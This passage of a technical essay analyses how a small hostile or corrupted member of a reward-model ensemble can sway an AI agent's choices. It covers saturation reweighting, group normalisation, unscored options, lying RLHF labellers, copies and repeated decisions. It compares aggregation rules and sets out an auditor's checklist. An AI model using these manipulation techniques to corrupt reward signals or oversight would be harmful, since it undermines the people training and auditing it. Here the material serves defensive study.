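Whether the harm is real depends on what the scores above the cap mean. If a hypothesis's scores are numbers of lives, the differences between A, B and C matter a great deal. If the scores are very high ones from a reward model, given to responses unlike anything in its training data, the differences may be noise, and treating the options as tied may be no worse than ranking them.

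Replacing the ceiling with a smooth curve doesn't help much. On the curve 1 − e^(−r/100), A scores 0.63, so the adversary can no longer get A chosen. But the scores of B and C differ by only 0.00005, so the adversary can still make the agent save 1,000 people instead of 100,000.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* measures an objective's saturation by taking its average score over a batch of responses, subtracting the minimum, and dividing by the width of the range of possible scores. A result near 1 means the objective is close to its ceiling. An auditor should calculate this only for the options that could win. If the honest members score half of all options 0 and the other half 1, the ratio for the full set is 0.5, which looks harmless even though those members can't distinguish between the good options.

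The paper multiplies each objective's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is this saturation ratio and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. This reduces the weight of saturated objectives, so training concentrates on the ones with room to improve. That makes sense for honest objectives such as correctness and format, although the paper warns that unused range isn't always achievable. The method could be dangerous with an adversary in the mixture. Suppose s is 0.95 for the honest objectives and 0.5 for an adversary that starts with 3% of the weight. The adversary's share rises to 24% when γ is 1 and to 76% when γ is 2. The adversary can also keep its ratio low by giving most responses poor scores.

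Some training methods for language models amplify the problem in another way. They sample several responses to the same prompt, subtract the group's mean from each response's total score, and divide by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the honest members score all four responses 1, while an adversary with a weight of 0.03 scores two of them 1 and two 0. The totals are 1.00 and 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.015, so the training signals become +1 and -1. An adversary with a weight of 0.0003 would produce the same signals, because the weight cancels out in the division. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives this cancellation for a small extra reward added to a reward for giving the majority answer. It also notes that the responses may all agree on a wrong answer.

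*Learning When to Think* (2026) avoids this effect by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which would leave signals of only +0.015 and -0.015 here. *GDPO* (2026) normalises the rewards separately before adding them. The honest members' identical scores then become 0, and the adversary's signals keep their weight of 0.03. The adversary therefore still supplies the only signal for that group of responses, though a small one.

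An agent choosing between options can recover the lost information with a second round. It keeps every option whose capped total is within 0.03 of the highest, then rescales each member's uncapped scores to run from 0 to 1 over those options alone. In the example, the honest members' rescaled scores are 0 for A, 0.009 for B and 1 for C. C totals 0.97 and A totals 0.03, so the agent picks C. This also works for a compressed scale. However, the second round magnifies trivial differences as well as important ones, so a designer should only use it if the uncapped scores are meaningful.

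### Options that few members have scored

The damage bound assumes that every member scores every option. Allouah and colleagues point out that a single malicious voter can set the score of any item that no honest voter has scored, whether the system uses a mean or a median.

A mixture might have 100 equally weighted members, 3 of them adversarial. The 97 honest members score a good option 0.6 and the adversaries score it 0, so it averages 0.582. Any honest member would score a second, bad option 0.2, but the adversaries score it 1. The system averages only the scores it has, so if no honest member scores the bad option, it averages 1 and beats the good one.

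| Honest members who score the bad option | Its average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.38 |
| 97 | 0.22 |

The bad option wins if three or fewer honest members have scored it. The loss is then 0.4, about 13 times what the damage bound allows for 3% of the weight, because the adversaries supply at least half of that option's scores.

Honest voters may leave many options unscored. In one of Allouah and colleagues' simulations, honest voters scored about 8% of the options while malicious voters scored all of them. At those rates, 3 malicious voters among 100 would supply about 28% of all scores. If the honest voters chose options at random, about 300 out of every million options would be scored only by malicious voters, and an agent searching for the highest average score would tend to find them.

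Fujisaki and Yang (2026), in *Hijacking online reviews*, examined how much damage a single malicious reviewer can do when popular items attract more attention. The reviewer did the most damage when there were few earlier honest reviews. Attacks that targeted a few items, boosting bad ones and suppressing good ones, were especially effective at promoting bad items.

Reward models can have the same problem without any visible gaps, because a network produces a score for every response. If the network wasn't trained on a certain kind of response, its score for that kind is effectively missing, like the arbitrary reward for lava in *Inverse Reward Design*.

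To check whether a small minority could decide the outcome, an auditor can add up the weight of the members that have really assessed the winning option. If hostile members hold 3% of the total weight, and the members that have assessed the option hold only 10%, the hostile members may control up to 30% of its score. When a member is a reward model, the auditor has to judge whether its training data included similar responses.

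Counting each missing score as 0 restores the damage bound, since the bad option's total can't exceed 0.03 if only the adversaries score it. But this prevents the agent from choosing a good option that nobody has examined yet. A less restrictive fix is to ask randomly chosen members to score any option that is about to win. Members shouldn't be able to volunteer, because the adversaries would do so first. Allouah and colleagues instead limit how far each voter can move any option's score, which requires a different combination rule.

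### A limit on total size

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model using people's comparisons of its outputs. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study labellers who misreport their preferences to influence the result. They prove that one dishonest labeller can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad under an existing method that maximises the labellers' total reward, even though each labeller's reward function is limited in size.

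In the model, every option has a list of features, and each labeller assigns each feature a number for how much they value it. A labeller's score for an option is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the labeller's number for it. The limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squares of all the labeller's numbers, so a labeller can use the whole limit on one feature.

The proof uses k labellers, an allowance of B and three features. If k is 33, one dishonest labeller makes up about 3% of the group. If B is 32, each of the 32 honest labellers values the first feature at B/(k − 1) = 1 and the others at 0. The dishonest labeller values only the second feature, also at 1, and nobody values the third.

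| Option | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | True total | Total after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 | 31.9968 | 31.9968 |
| b | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.01 | 31.9984 |

If everyone reports their values honestly, option a wins easily and the dishonest labeller gets nothing. So the dishonest labeller claims to value the third feature at 32 and the others at 0. Option b now wins by 0.0016. The true total falls from almost 32 to 0.01, and the only person who benefits gains 0.01.

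This loss is real but within the damage bound. Each honest labeller loses about 1 point. The dishonest labeller's reported scores span a range of 32 and its weight is 1/33, so the bound is 32 × (1/33)/(32/33), or exactly 1. The result is "almost arbitrarily bad" in the sense that nearly all of the available value disappears. Kleine Buening and colleagues also sum the labellers' rewards in this proof, although they define welfare as the average. The average loss is therefore about BL/k, where L is the maximum length of an option's feature list, not the BL they state.

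The attack relies on the honest labellers using only 1/32 of their allowance, so it is partly another case of a compressed scale. If each of them valued the first feature at 32, option a would total almost 1,024 and the lie would fail. But the third feature makes the lie much easier, because nobody else cares about that feature and so no honest reports offset the false one.

An auditor can check for this by calculating how much each source contributes to the combined value of every feature. Here, one labeller supplies the entire value of the third feature. An honest specialist who noticed something the others missed could produce the same pattern, so the auditor should also ask whether the feature matters. If the members are neural networks without labelled features, the auditor can still remove members and see how the result changes. In this example, removing the dishonest labeller leaves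 option a ahead by almost 32.

A limit of 1 on each feature would also stop this attack, because the dishonest labeller could add only about 1 to option b. This protection weakens as the number of neglected features grows. With 1,024 of them, a labeller could value each at 1 and still have a list of length 32. An option with equal amounts of all 1,024 features could gain 32 points from that labeller alone. Normalising each labeller's scores over the available options is more reliable. Every honest labeller then scores a at 1 and b at 0, and a wins by 32 to 1. Taking the median of the reported values for each feature also works here, since the median value of the third feature is 0.

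### Copies

Limiting each member's weight gives little protection if one source can supply many members. Suppose there are 32 honest members, a hostile source adds copies of its own hypothesis, and all members have equal weight.

| Hostile copies | Share of the weight | Damage bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 0.031 |
| 4 | 11.1% | 0.125 |
| 10 | 23.8% | 0.313 |
| 32 | 50% | 1 |

No member ever has more than about 3% of the weight, and every score is within the cap. The bound is still correct, but a designer who counts members instead of sources will put the wrong number into it. The additional weight from its copies lets a source overturn clear preferences as well as near-ties. Copies can also appear by accident, for example when several reward models start from the same base model.

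Comparing members' scores will find careless copies. It is much less useful against an adversary, which can add small random differences and needs the copies to agree only on the decision it wants to change. Honest members also agree often because they are meant to measure the same thing, so agreement on unusual mistakes is better evidence of a common source.

Giving weight to sources is safer than giving it to members. Each supplier, dataset or base model gets a fixed weight, which its members share. Ten copies from a source with 3% of the weight would then have 0.3% each. The designer also has to stop suppliers from inventing new sources, which may be difficult on an open platform. Facebook removed more than 15 billion fake accounts in two years, according to Allouah and colleagues.

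*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that adding near-duplicates of existing responses can change the results of a standard method for learning rewards from comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sets out two requirements: a response and its near-copy should receive almost the same reward, and adding the copy should hardly change the rewards of other responses. A weighted version of the learning method meets both requirements if people's preferences change smoothly between similar responses.

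Neither result prevents one source from adding more members, but copied options do affect the coin toss used in near-ties. If an adversary can add 98 near-copies of its preferred option, a random choice among these 99 options and one rival will pick one of the adversary's 99% of the time. The agent should therefore group similar options and choose between the groups first.

### Repeated decisions

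Because losses add up, an adversary with 3% of the weight can lower the honest members' total score by about 31 points over a thousand decisions. Suppose 999 of the decisions have one unit of real value at stake and the remaining one has a million, but the mixture rescales every decision to run from 0 to 1. The adversary can do at most 31 units of damage across the 999 small decisions and about 31,000 on the large one, so it can do almost all the harm it is capable of by interfering in only one decision in the thousand.

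Rewarding members for a good record may make this worse. Suppose a member loses a tenth of its weight each time it makes a mistake. The honest members each make one mistake in every hundred decisions, and the adversary makes none while it waits. After 1,000 decisions, the adversary's share of the weight has grown from 3% to 8%. After 3,000, it is 42%, and the damage bound has risen from 0.031 to 0.73.

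Simulations of Community Notes show that members that are honest most of the time can be hard to filter out. In Community Notes, users of the social network X write corrections to misleading posts, and other users rate them 0, 0.5 or 1. The system publishes a note if raters with different biases find it helpful. It counts only raters who match its verdicts at least two-thirds of the time, so a rater can lie about a quarter of the notes and still be counted.

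*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the real Community Notes algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. The simulated bad raters rated unhelpful notes honestly and reversed their ratings only for notes good enough to publish. The algorithm's filter for unreliable raters removed most of them when they made up less than about 10% of raters. At about 12%, they changed so many verdicts that the filter no longer classed them as unreliable, and the system published only unhelpful notes.

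Bad raters who attacked only notes with one political leaning had to make up about 20% of all raters to suppress every target, and the other notes were unaffected. When honest raters were polarised or chose notes according to their bias, bad raters could suppress 90% of their targets with as little as 5% of the total. So 3% would probably not have been enough in these simulations. However, the algorithm doesn't use a weighted sum, and the exact thresholds may not carry over to other systems.

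An overall accuracy score would hardly reveal a member that distorts only one important decision, so auditors should break results down by topic and stakes. In the simulations with targeted attacks, the share of targeted notes that the system published fell from about 20% to 1%, which would be a clear warning. But Truong and colleagues point out that someone has to know which notes were targeted, and the algorithm's own estimates of bias can be inaccurate when many raters are bad.

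A designer can also limit how often each source may decide the outcome. Once a source reaches its limit, the agent ignores its vote whenever that vote would be decisive. If a source with 3% of the weight can change only ten decisions in a thousand, the total loss falls from about 31 points to 0.31. However, the same limit would apply to an honest minority, and an adversary could save its decisive votes for the most important decision. For irreversible or unusually important decisions, the agent should act only if its choice would stay the same after removing any group of sources with 3% of the weight, and otherwise ask a person.

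### A checklist for an auditor

1. Add up the weight by source and decide how much of it could be hostile, including any weight that sources have gained through a good record. Call this total e.
2. For a sample of real decisions, list every option whose total is within e of the winner's. Remove the sources that most favour the winner and see whether any of these rivals overtakes it before you have removed more than e.
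3. If one does, compare the two options on the remaining members' uncapped scores, in real units where possible. A small difference suggests a harmless tie. A large one points to saturation or a compressed scale.
4. Work out how much of its range each source used on the decision, and which sources were alone in valuing a feature of the winner.
5. Check how much of the weight has really assessed the winner. If it is less than about ten times e, get more assessments before relying on the total.
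6. Count how often each source has changed the outcome, and examine the most important decisions separately from the rest.

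## Choosing the rule that combines capped objectives

A weighted sum of capped scores limits what an adversary can do, but a designer could combine the scores in other ways. Some of these rules withstand a corrupted member better than the sum does, and a few work without a cap. Others seem cautious but give the adversary more power.

### One corrupted reward model in seven

Suppose a company uses seven equally weighted reward models to choose between two responses, and someone has corrupted the seventh.

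| Reward model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (corrupted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Response B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |

The mean is the weighted sum with equal weights. The median is the middle score after sorting. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest scores for each response and averages the rest. The minimum keeps only the lowest score. A variance penalty subtracts λ times the variance from the mean, where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The designer chooses λ, and a higher λ lowers the combined score more when the objectives disagree.

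| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.686 | 0.657 | A |
| Trimmed mean (one score off each end) | 0.796 | 0.600 | A |
| Median | 0.800 | 0.600 | A |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.600 | B |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.25 | 0.666 | 0.652 | A |
| Variance penalty, λ = 1 | 0.607 | 0.638 | B |

The damage bound already guaranteed that A would win under the mean. One corrupted model in seven can lower the honest models' average score by at most 1/6, or about 0.167, and A leads by 0.20 on that average.

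Under the minimum, only the corrupted model's score of 0 counts for A. B would have won even if that model had scored A at 0.59 and given B its honest score of 0.60.

The variance penalty fails more gradually. A's variance is 0.079 and B's is 0.020, because the false 0 is further from the honest scores than the false 1 is. The penalty outweighs A's lead in the mean once λ exceeds about 0.49.

If more models are corrupted in the same way, the rules fail at different points.

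| Corrupted models | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | A |
| 3 | B | B | A |
| 4 | B | B | B |

When adversaries hold less than half of the weight, each option's median score lies between its lowest and highest honest scores. If every honest score for A is above every honest score for B, A therefore has the higher median whatever the adversaries report, even without a cap. A trimmed mean gives the same guarantee if it drops at least as many scores from each end as there are adversaries.

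The median's guarantee is much weaker when the honest models disagree. Suppose three of the six honest models score A at 1, the other three score it at 0, and all six score B at 0.1. If the corrupted model scores A at 0, A's median is 0 and B wins. Choosing B instead of A lowers the honest models' average score from 0.5 to 0.1, a loss of 0.4. The capped mean would have picked A, and it could never have lost more than 0.167. So the capped mean is safer than the median unless the honest models mostly agree.

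### How much weight it takes to dictate the ranking

Szabo and colleagues compare four rules by k-fanaticism, their test of whether new theories with a total weight of at most k can take over in every situation. The new theories take over if the full mixture ranks the actions exactly as the new theories alone would, and the original theories alone would have ranked them differently. The value of k is between 0 and one half.

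| Rule | Values of k for which it is k-fanatical |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum without a cap | all, however small |
| Minimum | all, however small |
| Trimmed mean that drops up to a weight of t from each end | only those above t |
| Median | none |

As before, the proof for the weighted sum relies on enormous scores, which a cap prevents.

The proof for the minimum does not require large numbers. Let m be the lowest score that any original theory gives to any action. The new theory scores the current favourite m − 2 and everything else m − 1. Its scores are now the lowest for every action, so it alone determines the ranking, whatever its weight. (The published proof mistakenly treats the action with the lowest minimum as the favourite, instead of the one with the highest, but the theorem still holds once this is corrected.) The steps of 1 and 2 could be as small as we like, so a cap offers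 little protection. If m is already the lowest score the cap allows, the new theory can still give every action that score and make them all tie.

An example with one original theory, which scores one action 1 and another 0, shows when the trimmed mean stops a small group of new theories from changing the ranking. If the new theories have a total weight of at most t, the rule drops all of them, whether their scores are high or low, and the original ranking stands. The rule can't drop a new theory with a weight above t, so that theory can overturn the ranking with large scores, as it could under the weighted sum. A designer who uses the trimmed mean should therefore also keep the cap, in case the adversary has more weight than expected.

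The median passes the same test for any weight below one half, because the original theory then has more than half the total weight, so its score is always the median.

Anyone implementing the trimmed mean should also correct its formula. Szabo and colleagues set the weights of the dropped theories to zero but don't divide by the remaining weight, although their worked example does. Suppose t is 0.1 and three theories have weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Their scores are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 for one action, and 0.75, 0.76 and 0.74 for another. The rule drops both theories with weight 0.1 for the first action, leaving a total of 0.64, but only one of them for the second, leaving 0.667, so the second action wins. Dividing by the remaining weights gives 0.80 and 0.741, so the first action correctly wins.

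### What the median gives up

The median resists fanaticism by ignoring how much is at stake. Szabo and colleagues point out that a theory with more than half the credence always determines the choice, however high the stakes are for the other theories.

In the earlier example, a person thinks it 49% likely that an animal species has moral standing. Harming the animals scores 0.51 on the majority view and 0 on the minority view, while sparing them scores 0.50 and 1. The median is 0.51 for harming and 0.50 for sparing, so a person who uses the median harms the animals for a gain of 0.01. The capped mean is 0.26 for harming and 0.745 for sparing, so a person who uses it spares them. Szabo and colleagues suggest a moderate amount of trimming as a compromise and leave the best amount for later research.

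The median also depends on each member's zero point, which makes no difference to a weighted sum.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Here A wins. If we subtract 0.5 from both of member 3's scores, its preferences don't change, but the medians become 0.30 and 0.40 and B wins. A designer who uses a median, a minimum or a trimmed mean therefore has to justify what a score of 0 means for each member, as well as the size of a unit.

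### Limiting how far one member can move a score

Allouah and colleagues propose a different requirement called Lipschitz resilience. A rule meets it if removing any one voter changes each option's score by at most some fixed number L. F malicious voters can then change an option's score by at most F × L.

Neither the plain mean nor the median meets this requirement. One member with an enormous score can move the mean arbitrarily far, and one extra member can move the median across the whole gap between two evenly matched camps. Capping scores fixes the mean if every member scores every option. With n members and scores between 0 and 1, removing one member changes the mean by at most 1/n. But if only one member scores an option, that member alone decides its score.

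Allouah and colleagues solve this with a quadratically regularised median, which is the number z that minimises

z²/(2L) + |z − s₁| + |z − s₂| + … + |z − sₙ|,

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores that voters have given the option. We can picture this as a tug of war. Each voter pulls z towards their own score with a force of 1, and a spring pulls it back towards 0 with a force of z/L. An extra voter adds a force of at most 1, which the spring can balance by moving z no further than L. As L grows, the spring weakens and the result approaches the ordinary median.

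This deals well with options that few voters have scored. Suppose L is 0.01 and three adversaries among 100 voters are the only ones to score a bad option, at 1. The bad option gets 0.03, while a good option that the 97 honest voters score 0.6 and the adversaries score 0 gets 0.6. But a new option needs many voters before it can win. If ten honest voters score it 0.9 and nobody else scores it, it gets only 0.10.

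The rule is much less useful for a small ensemble. In the seven-model example, six models pull A upwards and one pulls it down, for a net force of 5. All seven pull B upwards until it reaches 0.60. When L is 0.1, A gets 0.50 and B gets 0.60, so B, the corrupted model's choice, wins. A wins only if L is above 0.12, so the rule can limit each model only slightly more than the ordinary capped mean of seven models, which already limits each to 1/7, or about 0.14.

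A median discards information about how strongly voters feel, so Allouah and colleagues also developed a clipped mean to recover it. The rule calculates a regularised median with L/4 in place of L, moves any score more than nL/4 from that median to the nearest edge of that interval, and averages the results. Here n is the number of voters who score the option, so the interval widens as more voters score it. If all scores lie between −Δ and Δ, the rule equals the plain mean once there are at least 8Δ/L voters. For scores between −0.5 and 0.5 and an L of 0.01, that takes 400 voters. With seven reward models, small values of L make the interval so narrow that the rule clips honest scores, and it picks A only if L is above about 0.25.

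### When every member has an incentive to lie

The damage bound holds whatever the adversarial members report, but it assumes the others are honest. If the members represent people with competing interests, all of them may exaggerate. A method is strategyproof if nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labellers, a strategyproof method can achieve at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare in the worst case, even with unlimited data. They prove this by turning the method into a voting rule and applying the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under this theorem, a strategyproof voting rule without randomness either always follows one particular voter or has at most two options that can ever win.

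Suppose the method always follows labeller 1. That labeller values option a at 1 and option b at 0.99. The other six labellers value b at 1 and a at 0. The method picks a, which has a total value of 1 across all seven labellers, although b has a total of 6.99.

Picking a labeller at random and choosing their favourite option doesn't solve the problem. Labellers have no reason to lie about their favourites, but the method never chooses a compromise that is nobody's favourite, even if it nearly satisfies everyone. Suppose each of seven labellers has a different favourite worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all seven value a compromise at 0.99. Following a random labeller gives a total of about 1, while the compromise gives 6.93.

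To escape this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the agent can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently within a fixed range. Their pessimistic median algorithm estimates how much each labeller values each feature, with a margin of error, and takes the median value of each feature across the labellers. Many sets of medians are possible within those margins, and the algorithm chooses the policy whose lowest score across those sets is highest.

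If the estimates were exact, the best policy would raise every feature with a positive median as far as possible and lower every feature with a negative one, so only the sign of each median would matter. A labeller who likes a feature with a negative median can't change the sign by reporting a larger positive value, because that leaves the median where it was. With imperfect estimates, a labeller may gain a little from lying, but the possible gain shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons each labeller makes.

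The assumption about features is strong, and would fail if, for example, a chatbot couldn't make its answers more detailed without making them longer. The proof that the algorithm approaches the best policy as the number of labellers and comparisons grows also has a gap. It assumes that the median approaches the mean as labellers are added, which isn't true when opinions are skewed. Suppose 60% of labellers value a feature at −0.1 and 40% value it at 1. The mean is 0.34, so welfare is highest when the feature is as high as possible. But the median is −0.1, so the algorithm sets the feature as low as possible, and adding more labellers doesn't help.

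### The adversary that each rule imagines

The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty look like unrelated recipes. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They imagine an adversary that can change the weights on the ensemble's scores to make a response look as bad as possible. The adversary pays a cost equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new weights are from the original ones. With n equally weighted scores r₁ to rₙ, the response's score after the worst reweighting is

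−β log[(e^(−r₁/β) + … + e^(−rₙ/β))/n].

If β is very large, changing the weights costs too much, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches 0, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, and the result is the minimum. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is a variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For the seven reward models, the formula gives these scores:

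| β | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | 0.686 | 0.657 | A |
| 10 | 0.682 | 0.656 | A |
| 1 | 0.639 | 0.648 | B |
| 0.1 | 0.194 | 0.615 | B |
| approaching 0 | 0 | 0.600 | B |

The switch to B happens at a β of about 1.27.

The imaginary adversary in this formula can only lower a response's score. That is sensible if the danger is that reward models overrate some responses. Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with ten models, eight of which give a suspect response a high score while two give it a low one. Caution helps there because the two low scores are right. In the seven-model example, the low score is false, and more caution gives it more influence. The pessimistic rules therefore protect against most of an ensemble scoring a response too high, but are vulnerable to a single adversarial member that scores a response falsely low.

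A variance penalty can also lower scores more than the reasoning behind it justifies. With a β of 0.05, the bell-curve version gives A a score of about −0.10, although no model scored it below 0. The penalty also applies whether the outlying score is low or high. If six models score a response 0.2 and a seventh correctly scores it 1, a λ of 2 lowers the total to 0.16, below the 0.2 it would have received if all seven had scored it 0.2.

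For small ensembles, Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version as the default, because there is too little data to estimate anything more detailed. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%. They also divide by one less than the number of models when calculating the variance, which lowers the λ at which B wins in the example from 0.49 to 0.42.

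### Averaging or preparing for the worst

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that a weighted average is usually safer than a minimum. An agent that maximises the minimum ignores trade-offs. If one essential variable is already in a bad state, the agent will give up any amount of other value for a minuscule chance of improving that variable. If only one of a trillion trillion variables is essential but nobody knows which, the agent will refuse to risk any of them.

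Armstrong also argues more generally that anyone who recommends the minimum must have some reason to expect the average to go wrong. If they can state that reason, they can estimate how bad the problem is and add it to the average as a penalty, which the agent can then weigh against everything else. Armstrong says he hasn't fully proved this, and he admits that people may be too clever when they try to write down all their trade-offs, in which case a crude minimum might be safer in practice.

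The minefield comment below the essay challenges the step that turns the reason into a cost, because no fixed probability describes where an enemy who anticipates the driver will lay the mines. Suppose there are two roads, worth 1 and 0.8 to the driver, and the enemy can mine one of them, reducing its value to 0. A driver who thinks each road is equally likely to be mined takes the better one, expecting 0.5. The enemy anticipates this and mines that road, so the driver gets 0.

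The minimum doesn't help here either, because both roads have a worst case of 0. But if the driver takes the better road with probability 4/9 and the other with probability 5/9, the expected value is 4/9 whichever road the enemy mines. The driver has to consider the worst case, as supporters of the minimum say, but also has to be unpredictable.

Taking pessimistic hypotheses seriously makes sense in the minefield because the enemy controls which hypothesis is true. In the seven-model example, the enemy instead controls the output of one hypothesis, the corrupted reward model, so a rule that follows the most pessimistic output gives the enemy a veto. A designer worried about both threats can't simply make the rule more pessimistic.

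Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, offer a partial solution: consulting only hypotheses with enough credence. They want to block AI actions that might cause harm. Their rule sorts the hypotheses from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those above it. The rule then uses the highest estimate of harm among the hypotheses it keeps.

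| Hypothesis | Probability | Estimated chance of harm | Counts if α = 0.1 | Counts if α = 0.009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.05 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.90 | no | yes |

The estimated chance of harm is 0.02 when α is 0.1. Lowering α to 0.009 raises the estimate to 0.90, and the rule blocks the action.

A low α provides a probabilistic guarantee against underestimating harm. If the true hypothesis starts with probability p and α is below δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis always counts, however much data arrives, and the rule's estimate is never lower than the true chance of harm. For 95% confidence and a p of 0.2, α has to be below 0.01. But at that level, a hostile hypothesis with a probability of 0.02 can also block any action, because the threshold can't separate a true hypothesis that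 people consider unlikely from a corrupted one with the same credence.

Learning helps only if the corrupted hypothesis makes wrong predictions. Bengio and colleagues discuss two hypotheses that agree on everything except whether harm means real harm or recorded harm. They fit the data equally well until the recording system fails. The threshold α doesn't help when the weights are equal, as in the seven-model example. If α is at most 1/7, all seven models count. If α is higher, some drop out, but which ones depends on the order in which the tied models are listed.

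Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a simple game. An agent chose between ten levers for up to 25 turns, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. Over 10,000 games, a low α prevented nearly all explosions but blocked almost every action, so the agent earned very little. When α was close to 1, the rule rarely blocked an action and explosions were common. At values in between, the rule did about as well as averaging the hypotheses' estimates, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

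### Choosing at random from the better options

The minefield shows that a predictable agent is easier to exploit. Quantilisation is the best-known way to add randomness to an agent's choices. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it as an alternative to agents that always maximise. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a maximiser that is told to make money on the stock market and does so without regard for whether it causes a crash.

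A quantiliser starts with a base distribution that people already consider fairly safe, such as the probability that a competent person would choose each option. It ranks the options by score, keeps the best ones up to a total base probability of q, and picks one at random in proportion to their base probabilities. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formula in which options tied at the cut-off share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities. No option can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

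For example, suppose there are 10,000 equally likely responses, ten of which would be disastrous, and q is 0.1. Even if an adversary controls every score and ranks all ten disasters at the top, the agent has only a 1% chance of picking one. In general, if disasters have a base probability of b, the chance is at most b/q. This limit doesn't depend on the cap, the weights or the number of corrupted members, so it still holds when the honest members' scores have saturated and are the same for a good option and a terrible one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it.

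The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted one would come from. An adversary who can add options to it can raise b. The designer should also quantilise whole plans instead of separate steps. If each of 20 steps can become ten times as likely, a particular disastrous plan can become 10²⁰ times as likely.

Quantilisation reduces performance only slightly when good options are common. If the honest scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the ranking is correct, a q of 0.1 gives an average score of 0.95. But if only one option in a million solves a difficult problem, an agent with the same q picks it with a probability of one in 100,000. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects methods that weaken an agent's optimisation because they restrict its planning everywhere and would reduce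 performance too much. Choosing a good q is also difficult. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studied quantilising agents, had to set the agent's threshold by hand and left open whether an agent could adjust it as it learned.

### Moral parliaments and bargaining

Randomness can also apply to the members instead of the options. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates negotiate before voting. In proportional-chances voting, an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. A theory that assigns enormous stakes to a choice gets no extra power, because its power depends only on how many delegates it has. A capped weighted sum can be seen as a parliament that uses range voting, where each delegate scores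 every option and nobody bargains.

In the seven-model example, proportional-chances voting picks A with probability 6/7 and B with probability 1/7. The expected loss to the honest models is only about 0.03 when the hostile member votes for B, a mediocre option. It could instead vote for the worst option available, which a capped sum would hardly ever choose. An adversary with 3% of the votes would have a 95% chance of getting its way at least once in a hundred decisions.

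Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide the outcome, and then choosing the option with the most votes. The threat of a lottery encourages compromise because even delegates in a large majority want to remove the small chance of a terrible result. In their example, someone choosing dinner has 40% credence in a view that favours pork pie. The other 60% is split among views that give weight to animals or forbid pork, but these views disagree about whether to order clams or lentil curry. A simple vote might well choose the pie. After bargaining, Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, which no delegate strongly opposes.

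The delegates mustn't know that the lottery is a fiction. That's easy to arrange in a thought experiment, but a hostile supplier could read how the system works. Its delegates could then threaten to vote for a disaster, knowing that the vote would fail but that the honest delegates would take the threat seriously. But if the honest members agree with each other and the adversary has a share e of the delegates, the honest members lose e times their range in the worst lottery. They would never accept a compromise worse than that, so the limit on the damage is slightly lower than the bound for the capped sum.

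Even when every delegate is honest, a parliament can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, like the mixtures that rescale separately for each decision. Considering all of life's decisions in a single session would prevent such cycles, but Newberry and Ord accept that this would be far too complicated to give practical guidance.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, replace voting with trade. Each theory receives a share of the agent's resources equal to its credence, and can spend that share as it likes or make a deal with the others. When a deal is possible, the theories choose the one that maximises the product of their gains compared with no deal, which is called the Nash bargaining solution.

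Suppose a donor gives equal credence to a theory that favors more births and one that favors fewer. Splitting the money equally between the two causes would cancel out the effects, and neither theory would gain anything. Spending everything on malaria nets would gain each theory 3 points, for a product of 9, the highest available. A donor who maximizes the product of the gains therefore buys nets. Multiplying one theory's scores by a thousand multiplies every product by a thousand, so the choice stays the same. Under a weighted sum, all the money would go to the cause favored by the theory with the inflated scores.

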